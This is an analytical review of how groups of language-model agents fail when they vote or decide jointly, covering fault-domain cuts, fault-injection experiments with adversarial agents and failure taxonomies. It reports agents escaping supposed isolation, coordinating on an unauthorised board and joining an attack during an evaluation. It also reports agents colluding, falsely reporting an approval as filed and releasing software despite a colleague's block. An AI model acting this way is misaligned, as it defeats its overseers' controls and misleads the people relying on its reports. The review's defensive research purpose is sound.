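*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a more favourable result. One model produced 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and a panel of different models chose among them. The panel did better than the other methods tested on every benchmark that had room for improvement. On the benchmark with the largest gain, it was right 56.7 per cent of the time, compared with 36.7 per cent for the first model's most frequent answer. The paper attributes the gain to errors that were less correlated across models.

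The two results are compatible. Agents that get a mathematical problem wrong can give many different answers, while those that get it right give the same one. On a yes-or-no question, such as a vote on a fixed payment, there is only one wrong answer, so any two agents that err also agree.

Discussion before the vote can add another common cause of error, because one agent's mistake may persuade the rest. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), groups of small models exchanged views on factual claims, and some groups confidently agreed on false ones. The pattern of connections between the agents did little to predict what a group concluded. The largest of these models had nine billion parameters, and according to the paper, the findings may not extend to the leading models, which are far larger.

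### Counting root faults instead of agents

Measured correlations show that agents err together, but not why. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) traces each agent's information back to its sources. The paper calls an original failure, such as an outdated archive, a root fault. The agents that a root fault can reach form an epistemic fault domain. The structural cut is the smallest number of root faults that together reach enough agents to approve an action.

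Suppose a payment needs approval from three of four agents. A and B check deliveries in the company's archive, C uses the carrier's tracking service and D reads the warehouse log. Each agent can also make a mistake of its own, which counts as a root fault that reaches only that agent. No single root fault reaches three agents, but faults in the archive and the tracking service together reach A, B and C. The cut, which is the smallest number of root faults that can reach three agents, is therefore two.

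Now suppose the company discovers that the archive and the tracking service both copy their data from one logistics database. The graph then looks like this:

```
logistics database ──> delivery archive ──> A, B
                   └─> tracking service ──> C
warehouse log ───────────────────────────> D
```

A single error in the database reaches A, B and C, whose votes are enough to approve a payment, so the cut is one. The agents and their votes are the same as before, and the company has only learned more about the agents' sources. Such discoveries can lower the cut but never raise it.

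If X(r) is the set of agents that root fault r can reach and R is a set of root faults, then for a threshold of q votes the cut is

κ = min { |R| : |⋃ X(r)| ≥ q },

where the union runs over all r in R. The cut cannot exceed q, because q separate mistakes by individual agents are always enough.

He and Yu prove that a quorum of any size can have a cut of one. This happens when one root fault reaches every agent, as it could if a thousand agents all read the same database, because that fault alone covers every possible approving coalition. The theorem shows only that a group's large size doesn't prevent this, not that it is usual in large groups.

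They also prove that adding agents cannot raise the cut if the threshold stays the same, because every combination of faults that was enough before is still enough. In the payment scheme, though, a fifth agent raises the threshold from three votes to four. If E has its own source, a database fault still affects only three agents, so a wrong payment needs a second fault and the cut rises to two. If E also relies on the database, the cut stays at one.

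#### What the list of root faults leaves out

Every cut depends on a declared list of root faults. For a rule that requires two approvals out of three, He and Yu compare three different models reading the same evidence with three copies of one model, each reading separate evidence. The first group has a cut of one and the second a cut of two. But the list for this comparison contains no flaw common to all copies of a model. If the designer adds such a flaw to the list, the second group's cut also falls to one, because the flaw affects all three copies.

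A second theorem shows that if the cut is k, a wrong approval needs at least k root faults. The theorem assumes that approving an unsafe action always counts as a misjudgment, that every such misjudgment results from a fault on the list, and that the graph includes every agent each fault can reach. An unknown link between two databases violates the last condition, and false records of where an agent got its information could too. He and Yu therefore recommend treating unknown sources as shared. They propose a controller that blocks an approved action if the cut is below a set minimum. The company must then change the agents, the evidence or the threshold and collect new votes.

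The cut also does not measure how likely an error is. A payment that depends on one highly reliable database has a lower cut than one that depends on two services that are often wrong, but it may still be safer.

#### Simulations but no field evidence

The proofs show what follows from a given graph. He and Yu also simulated the two-out-of-three approval rule, using artificial reviewers instead of language models.

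| Reviewers | Evidence | Cut | Unsafe approvals after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Shared | 1 | 97.3% |
| Different models | Shared | 1 | 96.8% |
| Same model | Separate | 2 | 6.7% |
| Different models | Separate | 2 | 6.7% |

Separate evidence appears to matter far more than different models, but the simulation was bound to produce this result. He and Yu set the probability that each reviewer would err once a fault reached it, and the reviewers then erred independently at that rate. The figures confirm that the software implements the theory, but they don't measure how often a real model would notice that an archive entry looks wrong.

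To find that out, He and Yu prepared 120 tasks, such as deciding whether to delete a copy of a database. Each task comes with three sets of evidence, any one of which would be sufficient if accurate. In the 80 tasks where the action is unsafe, one set is false. The paper describes how to run the test on real models but reports no results from doing so.

### Common causes and coordination

Agents can make the same error without communicating or knowing of one another. For example, agents A, B and C can all approve a forged invoice because they read the same false record. Agents coordinate when they exchange messages or follow a common plan, so that one agent's behaviour depends on another's. Giving each agent separate evidence protects against a false record, but not against agents that have agreed to ignore the evidence.

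Coordination is also harder to predict from past errors. Agents that are rarely wrong together on ordinary invoices may still act together on an important one. Estimates such as those of Turkmen and colleagues assume that the pattern of errors stays the same, but agents with a common plan can change it at any time.

Byzantine fault models already allow agents to collude, as He and Yu note in their earlier paper, but the models limit the number of colluders to f. If D persuades C to join it, the payment group exceeds that limit. The same happens when one party holds several identities, but here the agents may start out separate and join forces later.

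Such groups can become very large. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scoring worked.

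The agents were not voting or signing certificates, so the incident does not measure how often voting agents collude, and joining the attack is not the same as breaking a voting rule. The scale still matters when choosing f, because about 700 agents joined the attack, and a voting group of 1,200 can tolerate at most 399 Byzantine members under partial synchrony.

Common causes may also have contributed, since all the agents came from one developer and were taking part in one evaluation. Although the counts alone cannot separate that influence from the effect of the messages, they show that the supposed isolation had failed. A company that bases f on the isolation of its agents therefore has to check every channel through which they could reach one another, including shared files and tools not intended for messages.

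## What experiments with language-model agents have tested

The proofs in the earlier sections cover everything a faulty agent could do, whereas an experiment covers only the faults its designers inject. They deliberately make certain agents fail in a certain way and observe how the rest of the group copes. At least five research teams have tested or simulated groups of language-model agents with faulty members. Their results range from a collapse caused by one faulty agent to perfect scores with six faulty agents out of seven, mostly because the teams define faults and success differently.

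### A number game that stalls without traitors

In the number game of Berdoz and colleagues, a group of 4, 8 or 16 agents has 50 rounds to agree on one of the honest agents' starting numbers. No agent has a reason to prefer one number to another. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, small open models with about 8 and 14 billion parameters.

Even when every agent was honest, fewer than half of the runs ended in valid consensus.

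| Runs without faulty agents | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt mentions possible traitors | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt does not mention them | 75.4% |
| Both models, groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Both models, groups of 16 | 33.3% |

A conventional program would solve this task in one round by having every agent send its number to all the others and then adopt the smallest. The language models had no such rule and had to negotiate. Just mentioning possible traitors made the stronger model slower and less successful.

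Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, all running on Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs per setting. They prompted the Byzantine agents to appear cooperative while preventing the honest agents from all ending on the same number. According to the paper, even one Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. The honest agents usually ran out of time and seldom settled on an invalid number, so the attacks harmed liveness far more than validity.

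Some of these stalls may come from the rules of the game. In a group of twelve with four Byzantine agents, the two-thirds rule for stopping requires eight votes, so if the Byzantine agents refuse, one hesitant honest agent can keep the game going. The honest agents' prompt also contains two versions of the winning condition, one requiring all agents to propose the same number and the other requiring only the honest agents to do so. An honest agent that relies on the first version has no reason to stop while even one Byzantine agent proposes a different number.

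The validity condition is also too strict for any method to guarantee. Suppose nine agents open with nine different numbers and one agent is Byzantine. The others cannot tell which number came from the Byzantine agent, so any method of choosing might pick that number.

The simulation excludes equivocation, forged identities and suppressed messages. Byzantine agents could abstain from proposing or voting, so some runs may have included silence, but the results do not separate silence from other tactics. Berdoz and colleagues tested only one Byzantine strategy and one family of models, and larger or newer models might do considerably better.

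A traitor in this game can do damage just by refusing to stop. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) describes a similar game, with positions from 0 to 20, in which the program ignores the Byzantine agent's position when it checks for consensus. The traitor therefore cannot prevent consensus just by refusing to agree and has to influence the honest agents.

### Six faulty agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, report success with six Byzantine agents out of seven (85.7 per cent). They claim to exceed the 3f bound, which allows only two Byzantine agents in a group of seven.

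The agents solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test or responded to requests from XSTest, which checks whether models refuse requests that are actually harmless. For each test, Zheng and colleagues picked ten problems on which a strong model did well and a weak one did badly. The strong model served as the honest agent, and copies of the weak one served as the six Byzantine agents. The strong and weak models were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo in one version of the experiment, and Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3 8B in the other.

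Their method weighs answers by confidence.

1. Each agent answers the question and attaches a confidence between 0 and 1. In the GPT version, the model states its own confidence. In the Llama version, a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal activations, having learned from earlier examples which activations accompany correct answers.
2. Each agent compares its confidence with that of its neighbours in the network and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident.
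3. A final step pools all the answers and selects the one with the highest average confidence. The number of supporters matters only in a tie.

In one problem, nine rides at a fair cost 36 dollars with tickets or 30 dollars with a bracelet, so the bracelet saves 6 dollars. Six agents answered 18, each with a confidence of 0.005, and the seventh answered 6 with a confidence of 0.656. All six then adopted the seventh agent's answer.

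With the classifier and a network in which every agent received messages from every other, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14.3 per cent (one in seven) to 100 per cent on both tests. Self-reported confidence worked less well. It raised the share from 70 to 90 per cent on the mathematics problems, but only from 26 to 30 per cent on XSTest. In a tree-shaped network, the XSTest share fell from 20 to 9 per cent.

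#### Why the 3f bound still holds

The six weak agents followed the procedure, tried to answer correctly and did not falsify their confidence, so they were not Byzantine in the sense of the bound. When 70 per cent of the initial answers were right, the weak agents must have been right at least 65 per cent of the time, even if the one strong agent never erred. Their wrong answers would be epistemic faults in He and Yu's classification.

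The two settings also have different goals.

| | Byzantine agreement | The test by Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty agents | May do anything, including lie about their confidence | Weaker models that follow the procedure |
| Success | All correct agents decide the same | The selected answer matches the answer key |
| Scope of the claim | Every possible run | Ten selected problems per test and network |
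| Final decision | Each correct agent decides for itself | One step pools everybody's answers |

The last row matters a lot because the bound applies to groups without a trusted aggregator, and *Persuasion from Within* describes its final step as a global aggregator. If all agents trust one aggregator and accept its result, they agree automatically, however many of them are faulty.

The paper's figures show that a correct result did not require agreement among the agents. In a star-shaped network with a weak agent at the centre, the strong agent could communicate directly only with that agent. Two of the seven agents finished with the right answer and five with a wrong one, but the aggregator selected the right answer every time, so the round-level score was 100 per cent.

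A mathematics problem also has a right answer that a good solver can recognise alone. A classifier that detects when its model is right acts as an imperfect version of the validity oracle in He and Yu's list of assumptions. With a perfect oracle, one correct agent would be enough and the group would not need to vote. Agents deciding which of two genuine invoices to pay first would still have to reach agreement, because both invoices are valid.

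A single agent that lies about its confidence can defeat the method. If one of the six agents in the fairground problem had answered 18 with a confidence of 1, all the others would have adopted 18, including the agent that had the right answer.

### Separating weak agents from hostile ones

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this lie. They divide Byzantine agents into faulty ones, which follow the protocol but give wrong answers because of limited ability or chance errors, and adversarial ones, which ignore the protocol and may do anything, including sending different messages to different neighbours. They call all other agents reliable. Faulty agents may recover during a run if they learn from better answers, so Lee and colleagues regard them as only temporarily Byzantine.

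Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores the confidence that senders report. Every agent answers the question and then repeats the following steps for a fixed number of rounds:

- It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
- It scores their answers and its own for correctness, using its own model.
- Among the answers that scored below its own, it discards the lowest, up to a limit of F.
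- It shows its model the remaining answers with their scores and asks for an improved answer, which may be the old one.

Each agent makes one model call for its first answer and two in every round, so seven agents make 91 calls per question over six rounds.

#### A condition on the network

Discarding messages can disconnect a network. If the agents form a chain and one ignores a neighbour, nothing from that neighbour's side can reach it or pass through it. Lee and colleagues therefore require a network with enough alternative routes, which they call (F + 1)-robust. This means that for any two non-overlapping sets of agents, at least one set contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that set.

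Seven agents that can all reach one another meet this condition for F = 3, because the smaller of any two non-overlapping sets has at most three members, each with at least four neighbours outside the set. A chain does not meet it even for F = 1, because splitting the chain in the middle leaves each agent with at most one neighbour in the other half.

The model also assumes that no reliable agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours. Every answer that a reliable agent keeps then has a score at least as high as the lowest score that agent gave to any reliable agent's answer, and information from at least one agent can still reach everyone after each agent has discarded up to F messages.

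These properties are much weaker than agreement. The scores come from language models and may be wrong, and the agent whose information reaches everyone may be hostile. The properties also do not require the reliable agents to finish with the same answer, so a limit of F = 3 among seven agents does not contradict the 3f bound either. The first property also fails for some faulty agents. A faulty agent that gives its own answer a very low score discards almost nothing, so it may keep a hostile answer that it rates below every reliable one.

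#### Results with a false confidence score

Most tests used four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversarial agent. The adversarial agent sent every other agent stored answers from a weak model, with a reported confidence of 1. The next table compares how often the two methods led a majority of the non-adversarial agents to the right answer in fully connected networks.

| Test | Strong model | Confidence weighting | Self-Anchored Consensus |
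|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from MATH | GPT-4o-mini | 49.0% | 78.0% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 47.2% | 74.6% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25, a mathematics competition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.0% | 93.3% |

The last test had four strong agents, three adversarial ones and no weak ones. Confidence weighting did very badly throughout, which confirms that its earlier success depended on honest confidence scores. In the commonsense test, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 85 per cent to 17 per cent after one adversarial agent misled them.

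Self-Anchored Consensus mostly limits the damage. On the first test in the table, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81 to 78 per cent over six rounds. With the Qwen models on MATH-500, it rose from 68 to 72 per cent, and the weak agents' accuracy rose from 42 to 55 per cent. In the GPT-5.6 Sol test, all four strong agents solved every problem at the start, so a simple majority vote among the seven initial answers would have been right every time. Six rounds of filtering and refining lowered accuracy to 93.3 per cent.

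Lee and colleagues also varied the number of hostile agents from one to three in groups of seven, with each added hostile agent replacing a weak one. On 30 problems, the majority of non-hostile agents was right between 83 and 97 per cent of the time, and this rate did not decline steadily as hostile agents were added. Groups of nine with one hostile agent gave similar results.

All these tests used the same hostile behaviour. The definition of an adversarial agent includes sending inconsistent messages, but no test injected them. The tests also didn't have a hostile agent write an answer designed to persuade the recipients' models, which is the obvious attack on a method that relies on those models' judgment.

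### A leaderless panel of evaluators

DecentLLMs, which Jo and Chanik Park proposed in 2025, also relies on the recipients' judgment, but it uses worker agents to answer and separate evaluator agents to judge. The evaluators score answers on five criteria, such as whether an answer contradicts known facts. The system then combines their scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. A few extreme scores move this point much less than they would move an average.

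The workers ran on up to nine open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and the evaluators on stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. On 100 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test, the system chose the right answer 71 times. Jo gives 64 correct answers for a protocol that requires two thirds of the votes and 50 for one that requires a majority. For both comparison figures, Jo assumed that the leader had an answer just good enough to collect the necessary votes, instead of letting agents vote on a leader's proposal. A group with a better leader would do better.

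Jo injected faults into both workers and evaluators. Byzantine workers inserted advertisements into their answers and changed numbers at random. Byzantine evaluators colluded with them by giving full marks to a Byzantine worker's answer and zero to every honest worker's answer.

Jo took one question with eight honest evaluators and added Byzantine ones to find how many it would take to make the system fail. With six, the system still chose a correct answer. With seven, it chose the answer containing an advertisement, even though the honest evaluators were still in the majority. Even when a minority can't drag a geometric median arbitrarily far, it can still move the median far enough to change the ranking. Disagreement among the honest evaluators makes this easier. For the same question, they gave the best answer scores from 66 to 100, and the panel as a whole ranked one wrong answer above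 two correct ones.

This experiment covers a single question, and the colluding evaluators' behaviour was fixed in advance. The Byzantine answers also contained obvious signs of tampering, and Jo acknowledges that this made them easy to score low. A subtle error in an otherwise excellent answer would be a harder test.

The threat model includes agents that stay silent or send different values to different recipients, but Jo did not inject either fault. The design relies on Byzantine reliable broadcast to handle both. This is a conventional procedure that ensures all honest recipients get the same message from a sender. Jo also found that the system took about 221 seconds to reach a decision however many agents were Byzantine, while the simulated leader-based protocols slowed down with each additional Byzantine leader. The comparison assumes the worst case, in which all the Byzantine agents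 lead one after another.

### The claim about stochastic agents

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* credits Jo and Park with proving a much stronger result: that language-model agents, whose outputs vary at random, require verification methods that no classical protocol provides.

The survey apparently means the DecentLLMs paper, which describes a system and reports experiments but contains no such proof. The system depends on classical methods, including reliable broadcast, digital signatures and a known limit on message delays. To deal with random variation, Jo assumes that honest agents' answers stay within a known probability distribution.

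Random outputs make an agent's judgment harder to audit, but they don't invalidate the classical guarantee of agreement. As long as the agent's software signs only one verdict per round, quorum overlap rules out two conflicting certificates, whichever verdict the model produces.

### Weighted votes with simulated malice

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, present Trusted MultiLLMN, the framework mentioned earlier that weights votes by reputation. One agent, the leader, proposes its answer, and the others vote for it unless they consider their own answers better. The proposal passes if its supporters hold more than two thirds of the total weight. An agent's weight is

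W = αA + βB,

where A reflects the quality of its past answers, B reflects how far the leader trusts it, and α and β add up to 1.

The threat model includes harmful answers, dishonest votes, contradictory votes to different recipients, collusion and deliberate silence, but the experiments do not make any agent do these things. Luo and colleagues had 15 volunteers rate ten models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and used the ratings to set the quality weights. The simulation represents a malicious agent only by its trust weight, which they drew from a normal distribution because they considered measuring trust outside the scope of the study.

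The measure of security is the probability that a proposal passes when each agent votes for it with probability p. At p = 0.9, the existing protocols succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time, and the weighted protocol improved on them by 1.2 per cent. This measures how easily a group reaches a decision, so a harmful answer proposed by a malicious leader would also count as a success if the group approved it.

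The safety proof assumes that f Byzantine agents hold no more than f/n of the total weight, which need not be true when weights differ. Suppose one of seven agents has earned a weight of 0.4 and the other six have 0.1 each. The first agent and any three others together hold 0.7, which is more than two thirds. If the first agent turns malicious, it can complete one certificate with three agents and a conflicting one with the other three. A group of seven could tolerate two Byzantine members if only their number mattered, but here one is enough to break safety. The company would have to limit the weight that Byzantine agents can hold, as well as their number.

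Two further tests used real models. In the first, volunteers rated answers from the weighted system 20.5 per cent higher on average than those from a single model, and 8.8 per cent higher than those from a group without the voting protocol. In the second, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Kimi each proposed how a self-driving car should avoid a collision in 20 accident scenarios, then voted on the proposals. The proposals they chose scored 92.25 out of 100, while the individual models averaged between 86 and 88. Luo and colleagues do not describe injecting a faulty agent into either test, so the results concern the quality of cooperative answers, not resistance to attack.

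### Which faults the experiments injected

In the next table, "injected" means the researchers made agents commit the fault. "Named only" means the threat model includes the fault but the experiments do not, and "excluded" means the experiment's rules prevent it. A dash means the experiment does not address the fault.

| Experiment | Silence | Wrong answer | Equivocation | Amnesia | Collusion | Misused key |
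|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Allowed, not measured separately | Injected | Excluded | – | – | Forged identities excluded |
| Zheng and colleagues | – | Injected, through weaker models | – | – | – | – |
| Lee and colleagues | – | Injected, with false confidence | Named only | – | – | – |
| Jo | Named only | Injected | Named only | – | Injected | – |
| Luo and colleagues | Named only | Named only | Named only | – | Named only | – |

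Four of the five experiments injected wrong answers or misleading proposals, and their results differ because they used different tasks, attackers and measures of success. Only Jo injected collusion, and the test of how many colluding evaluators the system could withstand used a single question. Agents could stay silent in the number game, but nobody measured the effect of silence.

None of the five experiments injected equivocation, amnesia or a misused key. Equivocation and amnesia account for every split in a Tendermint group with fixed membership, but the experiments don't show how a group of language-model agents would cope with either fault. Researchers would first need a protocol with locks to test amnesia, because in the number game and in Self-Anchored Consensus, an agent that changes its answer between rounds is doing what the rules intend.

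## Taxonomies drawn from recorded failures

Some researchers collect records of ordinary runs, without injecting faults, and classify whatever went wrong. They distinguish many ways agents misjudge or miscommunicate, but none of the lists discussed here has a category for equivocation or amnesia, the two faults that account for every split in a Tendermint group with fixed membership.

### How records become categories

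Cemri, Pan and colleagues presented the best-known list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of choosing them beforehand.

1. They collected more than 150 traces, which are full records of runs, from five frameworks for building groups of agents. A trace averaged over 15,000 lines.
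2. Annotators read the traces, gave each failure a short label and compared every new label with the existing ones.
3. They continued until further traces yielded nothing new, a point known as saturation.
4. They grouped related labels into failure modes, and the modes into broader categories.
5. Three annotators then applied the list to the same traces separately, compared their results and revised the list, in three rounds.

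The last step uses Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each find a certain failure in 10 of 100 runs, and their verdicts match on 90 runs. If each had picked ten runs at random, their verdicts would match on 82 on average. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90 per cent.

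In the first round, Cemri and colleagues reached an inter-annotator agreement (kappa) of only 0.24. They redefined, split, merged, added and deleted failure modes, and eventually reached 0.88. The final list has 14 modes.

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification issues | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
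| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

High agreement between annotators means that they apply the list in the same way, but the list can still be incomplete. If the list has no entry for double votes, no annotator will record one, and the omission will not lower their agreement.

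MAST's list of failure modes has stayed the same size while its dataset has grown. The April 2025 version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* reported just over 200 traces. The NeurIPS 2025 version has more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks, but its categories still come from an analysis of 150. Cemri and colleagues label traces in bulk with a language model, OpenAI's o1, whose labels agree with those of human experts at a kappa of 0.77. The larger dataset is more useful for estimating how common each mode is than for finding missing modes. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) also applied MAST to agents that handle computer outages, in a December post written with IBM Research.

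### What saturation covers

Suppose the payment company reads the records of 60 payments. The first 20 yield four categories of failure: late votes, misread amounts, ignored messages and runs that stop early. The next 20 add a fifth, approval without opening the delivery note. The last 20 add none, so the company stops with five.

In all 60 runs, however, the agents posted their votes on one shared board, so D could not equivocate between recipients by showing A a yes and B a no. Every payment also went through in the first round, so there was no second round in which an agent could commit amnesia by breaking a lock from the first. Another 600 runs of this kind would not have revealed either fault. If the company later switches to direct messages and allows several rounds, both faults become possible and its list is out of date.

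Saturation is also weak evidence that further runs of the same kind would reveal no new types of failure. If one run in ten contained a new type, a series of 20 runs would still have a 12 per cent chance of containing none.

Cemri and colleagues kept two frameworks out of the original analysis and later applied MAST to them, with a kappa of 0.79. This shows that the existing labels work on unfamiliar systems, but not how many failures have no label.

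MAST had reached saturation on one kind of system, but it left out many of the failures found in another. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work for different people or organisations, called principals, and hold information the other agents cannot see. They derived 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios. They found no counterpart in MAST for seven of the 20, including collusion and disagreement between two parties' records. Three MAST modes, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise in their setting because they presuppose a shared process. Shekkizhar and colleagues call the mapping approximate, and another team might have divided the failures differently.

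Joint decisions also include a case that MAST covers poorly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines three groups whose agents had to settle on a probability. In the first, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In the second, later agents did not check whether earlier ones had provided real evidence. The paper assigns both to MAST categories. In the third, trying to reach consensus anchored the agents to a midpoint, and the paper finds no clean match. It suggests mode 2.4 as the closest and describes it as agents interpreting the same target differently, but mode 2.4 in MAST is withholding information. Even when the annotators who developed a list agree closely, outsiders evidently may not use it the same way.

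### What bug reports leave out

The type of record also limits what a taxonomy can contain. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) sampled 385 of 13,602 closed bug reports and accepted code changes from 40 popular Python projects. Two coders classified the sample in batches of 25 and resolved disagreements after each batch. The resulting taxonomy has 34 fault types in four groups: reasoning and control, context and memory, tools and integration, and infrastructure. Infrastructure is the largest group, with 155 faults.

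They chose 385 items because a sample of that size estimates percentages to within five points, with 95 per cent confidence, but it can still miss some fault types entirely. A type with 27 examples among the 13,602 items would have about a 46 per cent chance of being absent from a random sample of 385.

Shah and colleagues then surveyed 145 developers, 122 of whom said that the taxonomy broadly reflected their experience. In free-text answers, respondents also named themes that it lacked or did not treat explicitly enough:

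- coordination between agents, such as circular dependencies between tasks or messages that another agent misinterprets
- output in the correct format that is logically wrong
- workflows that stall while waiting for human approval
- records that do not show the agents' intermediate steps
- agents that keep running and use up resources after they have finished a task

One respondent wrote that coordination causes the biggest problems in groups of agents, but the taxonomy's system coordination category contains only six faults and concerns software timing, such as parallel agents whose outputs become jumbled.

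The choice of records probably explains much of the gap. A bug report enters this dataset only if somebody noticed a problem and changed code or documentation to fix it. That includes a program crashing on a foreign character but not three agents believing a forged delivery note, because in that case the software worked as intended and there may be no line of code to correct. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the survey supports the taxonomy's relevance but does not show that it is complete.

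### Joint decisions between agents with separate principals

The taxonomy by Shekkizhar and colleagues is more recent and more relevant to joint decisions. The agents studied ran on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The four categories are discovery and delegation (an agent may fail to contact the right agent), grounding and consistency (it may work from a wrong picture of what the others hold), verification (it may rely on claims without checking them), and conduct and fidelity (it may act against its principal or the rules). Several of the failure modes could affect a vote or a joint approval.

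| Failure mode | Recorded example |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent records across parties | Two agents filed different origins for the same security incident |
| No re-check of a claim | Agents accepted a colleague's mistaken report that it had no web access |
| Detection without consequence | An escrow agent saw that two tracking numbers conflicted, but held the money instead of refunding the buyer |
| Undrawn conclusion | A seller accepted the first offer although its own files listed a term that would have brought its principal more |
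| Asserted capability | A specialist reported an approval as filed, but its lead agent found no record of it |
| Instruction over evidence | An agent released software despite a colleague's decision to block it |
| Collusion | Two car buyers agreed that only one of them would make an offer |
| Wrong timing of authority | Agents acted on approvals that had expired |

In the software release, the release agent would not show the security agent the file it needed to rule out malicious code in a package. The security agent therefore filed a decision to block the release, but the release agent, acting on a private instruction, filed a decision to ship. The task required both agents to consent, but nothing enforced this. A system that accepted releases only with both agents' signatures would have stopped this one, even if neither agent's judgment had been better.

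Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source on its own initiative to check another agent's factual claim. Agents did check when the procedure required it. For example, one release went through only after an automatic comparison had rejected an earlier version. This suggests that the payment company will not get four separate checks of the delivery note by telling four agents to work together. The voting software would have to require each agent to retrieve the note for itself.

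In the collusion study, some models colluded in almost every market when their instructions encouraged it, while others consistently refused. None colluded without such instructions, so the study provides no example of models coming up with the idea themselves.

The researchers used software and analysis agents to tag the runs, then checked the important tags by hand. They acknowledge that the tagging may have missed some failures and that the list is not exhaustive.

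### Starting from a rule instead

Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a run that does not achieve its objective, which leaves out runs in which the agents broke a rule and still got the right answer. Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, gives an example. Two independent reports, each with a weight of two, support one answer. Two others, each with a weight of three, support a second answer, but both are copies of the same news story. The rules say that copies count only once, so the first answer should win by four to three. In one run, the step that admits evidence counted both copies, which put the second answer ahead by six to four. The group still gave the first answer because the agent that combined the reports noticed the duplication.

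To catch such cases, Han proposes diagnostic contracts. Each contract states a rule, what counts as a breach of it, and which records can prove or disprove a breach. Like Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, Han then considers every execution that fits the available records. The records support a violation if all of these executions break the rule, rule one out if none does, and leave the verdict "unknown" if only some do.

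Han also proves that deleting records cannot reverse a verdict. Let W(E) be the set of executions that fit the records E, and let E′ be what remains after some records have gone. Fewer records rule out fewer executions, so

W(E) ⊆ W(E′).

If every execution in the larger set breaks the rule, or none does, the same is true of the smaller set. A definite verdict from partial records therefore agrees with the verdict from the full records, and deletion can only turn a definite verdict into "unknown". The proof requires that the records do not contradict one another and that nobody infers from a missing record that an event did not happen.

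The payment company could write its own contracts for the two Tendermint faults.

| Rule | Records that prove a breach by C | Records that rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| At most one precommit per round | Two precommits that C signed for different payments in one round | A complete log of C's signatures for the round, with only one precommit |
| No prevote against a lock without three prevotes that release it | C's precommit, its later prevote for another payment, and a complete log that lacks the three prevotes | The three prevotes that released C |

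The second row requires a complete log because proof of amnesia depends on the absence of votes. If the log has gaps, the verdict stays at "unknown".

#### Tests of the contracts

Han tested contracts for four mechanisms: delivering information to the right agent, deciding which evidence to admit, maintaining shared records, and turning a decision into an action. Each test replayed a run up to the point where one mechanism acts, then continued it three times, with the mechanism unchanged, broken, and restored. The group still answered correctly in 43 of 72 runs with broken admission rules. That number rose to 58 when the models had more room to finish their answers. Han built the tasks and the faults, so these figures do not measure how often this happens in deployed systems.

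A language model identified 26 per cent of the broken mechanisms when it read only the agents' public outputs, and 63 per cent when it could also read internal records. In 576 of 768 cases where the remaining records were not enough to settle the question, it still gave a definite verdict. Prompts that spelled out the contracts largely prevented this, but between a fifth and a third of the responses to them were unusable. Such overconfidence is a reason for caution about any taxonomy labelled by a language model, since the model may assign a category that the trace cannot support.

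#### What the contracts exclude

The added precision narrows the coverage. Han leaves out incentives, and also leaves out agents' reasoning errors unless they break a rule of one of the four mechanisms. A group that follows every procedure and still approves a forged invoice therefore commits no violation. The tests also break only one mechanism at a time.

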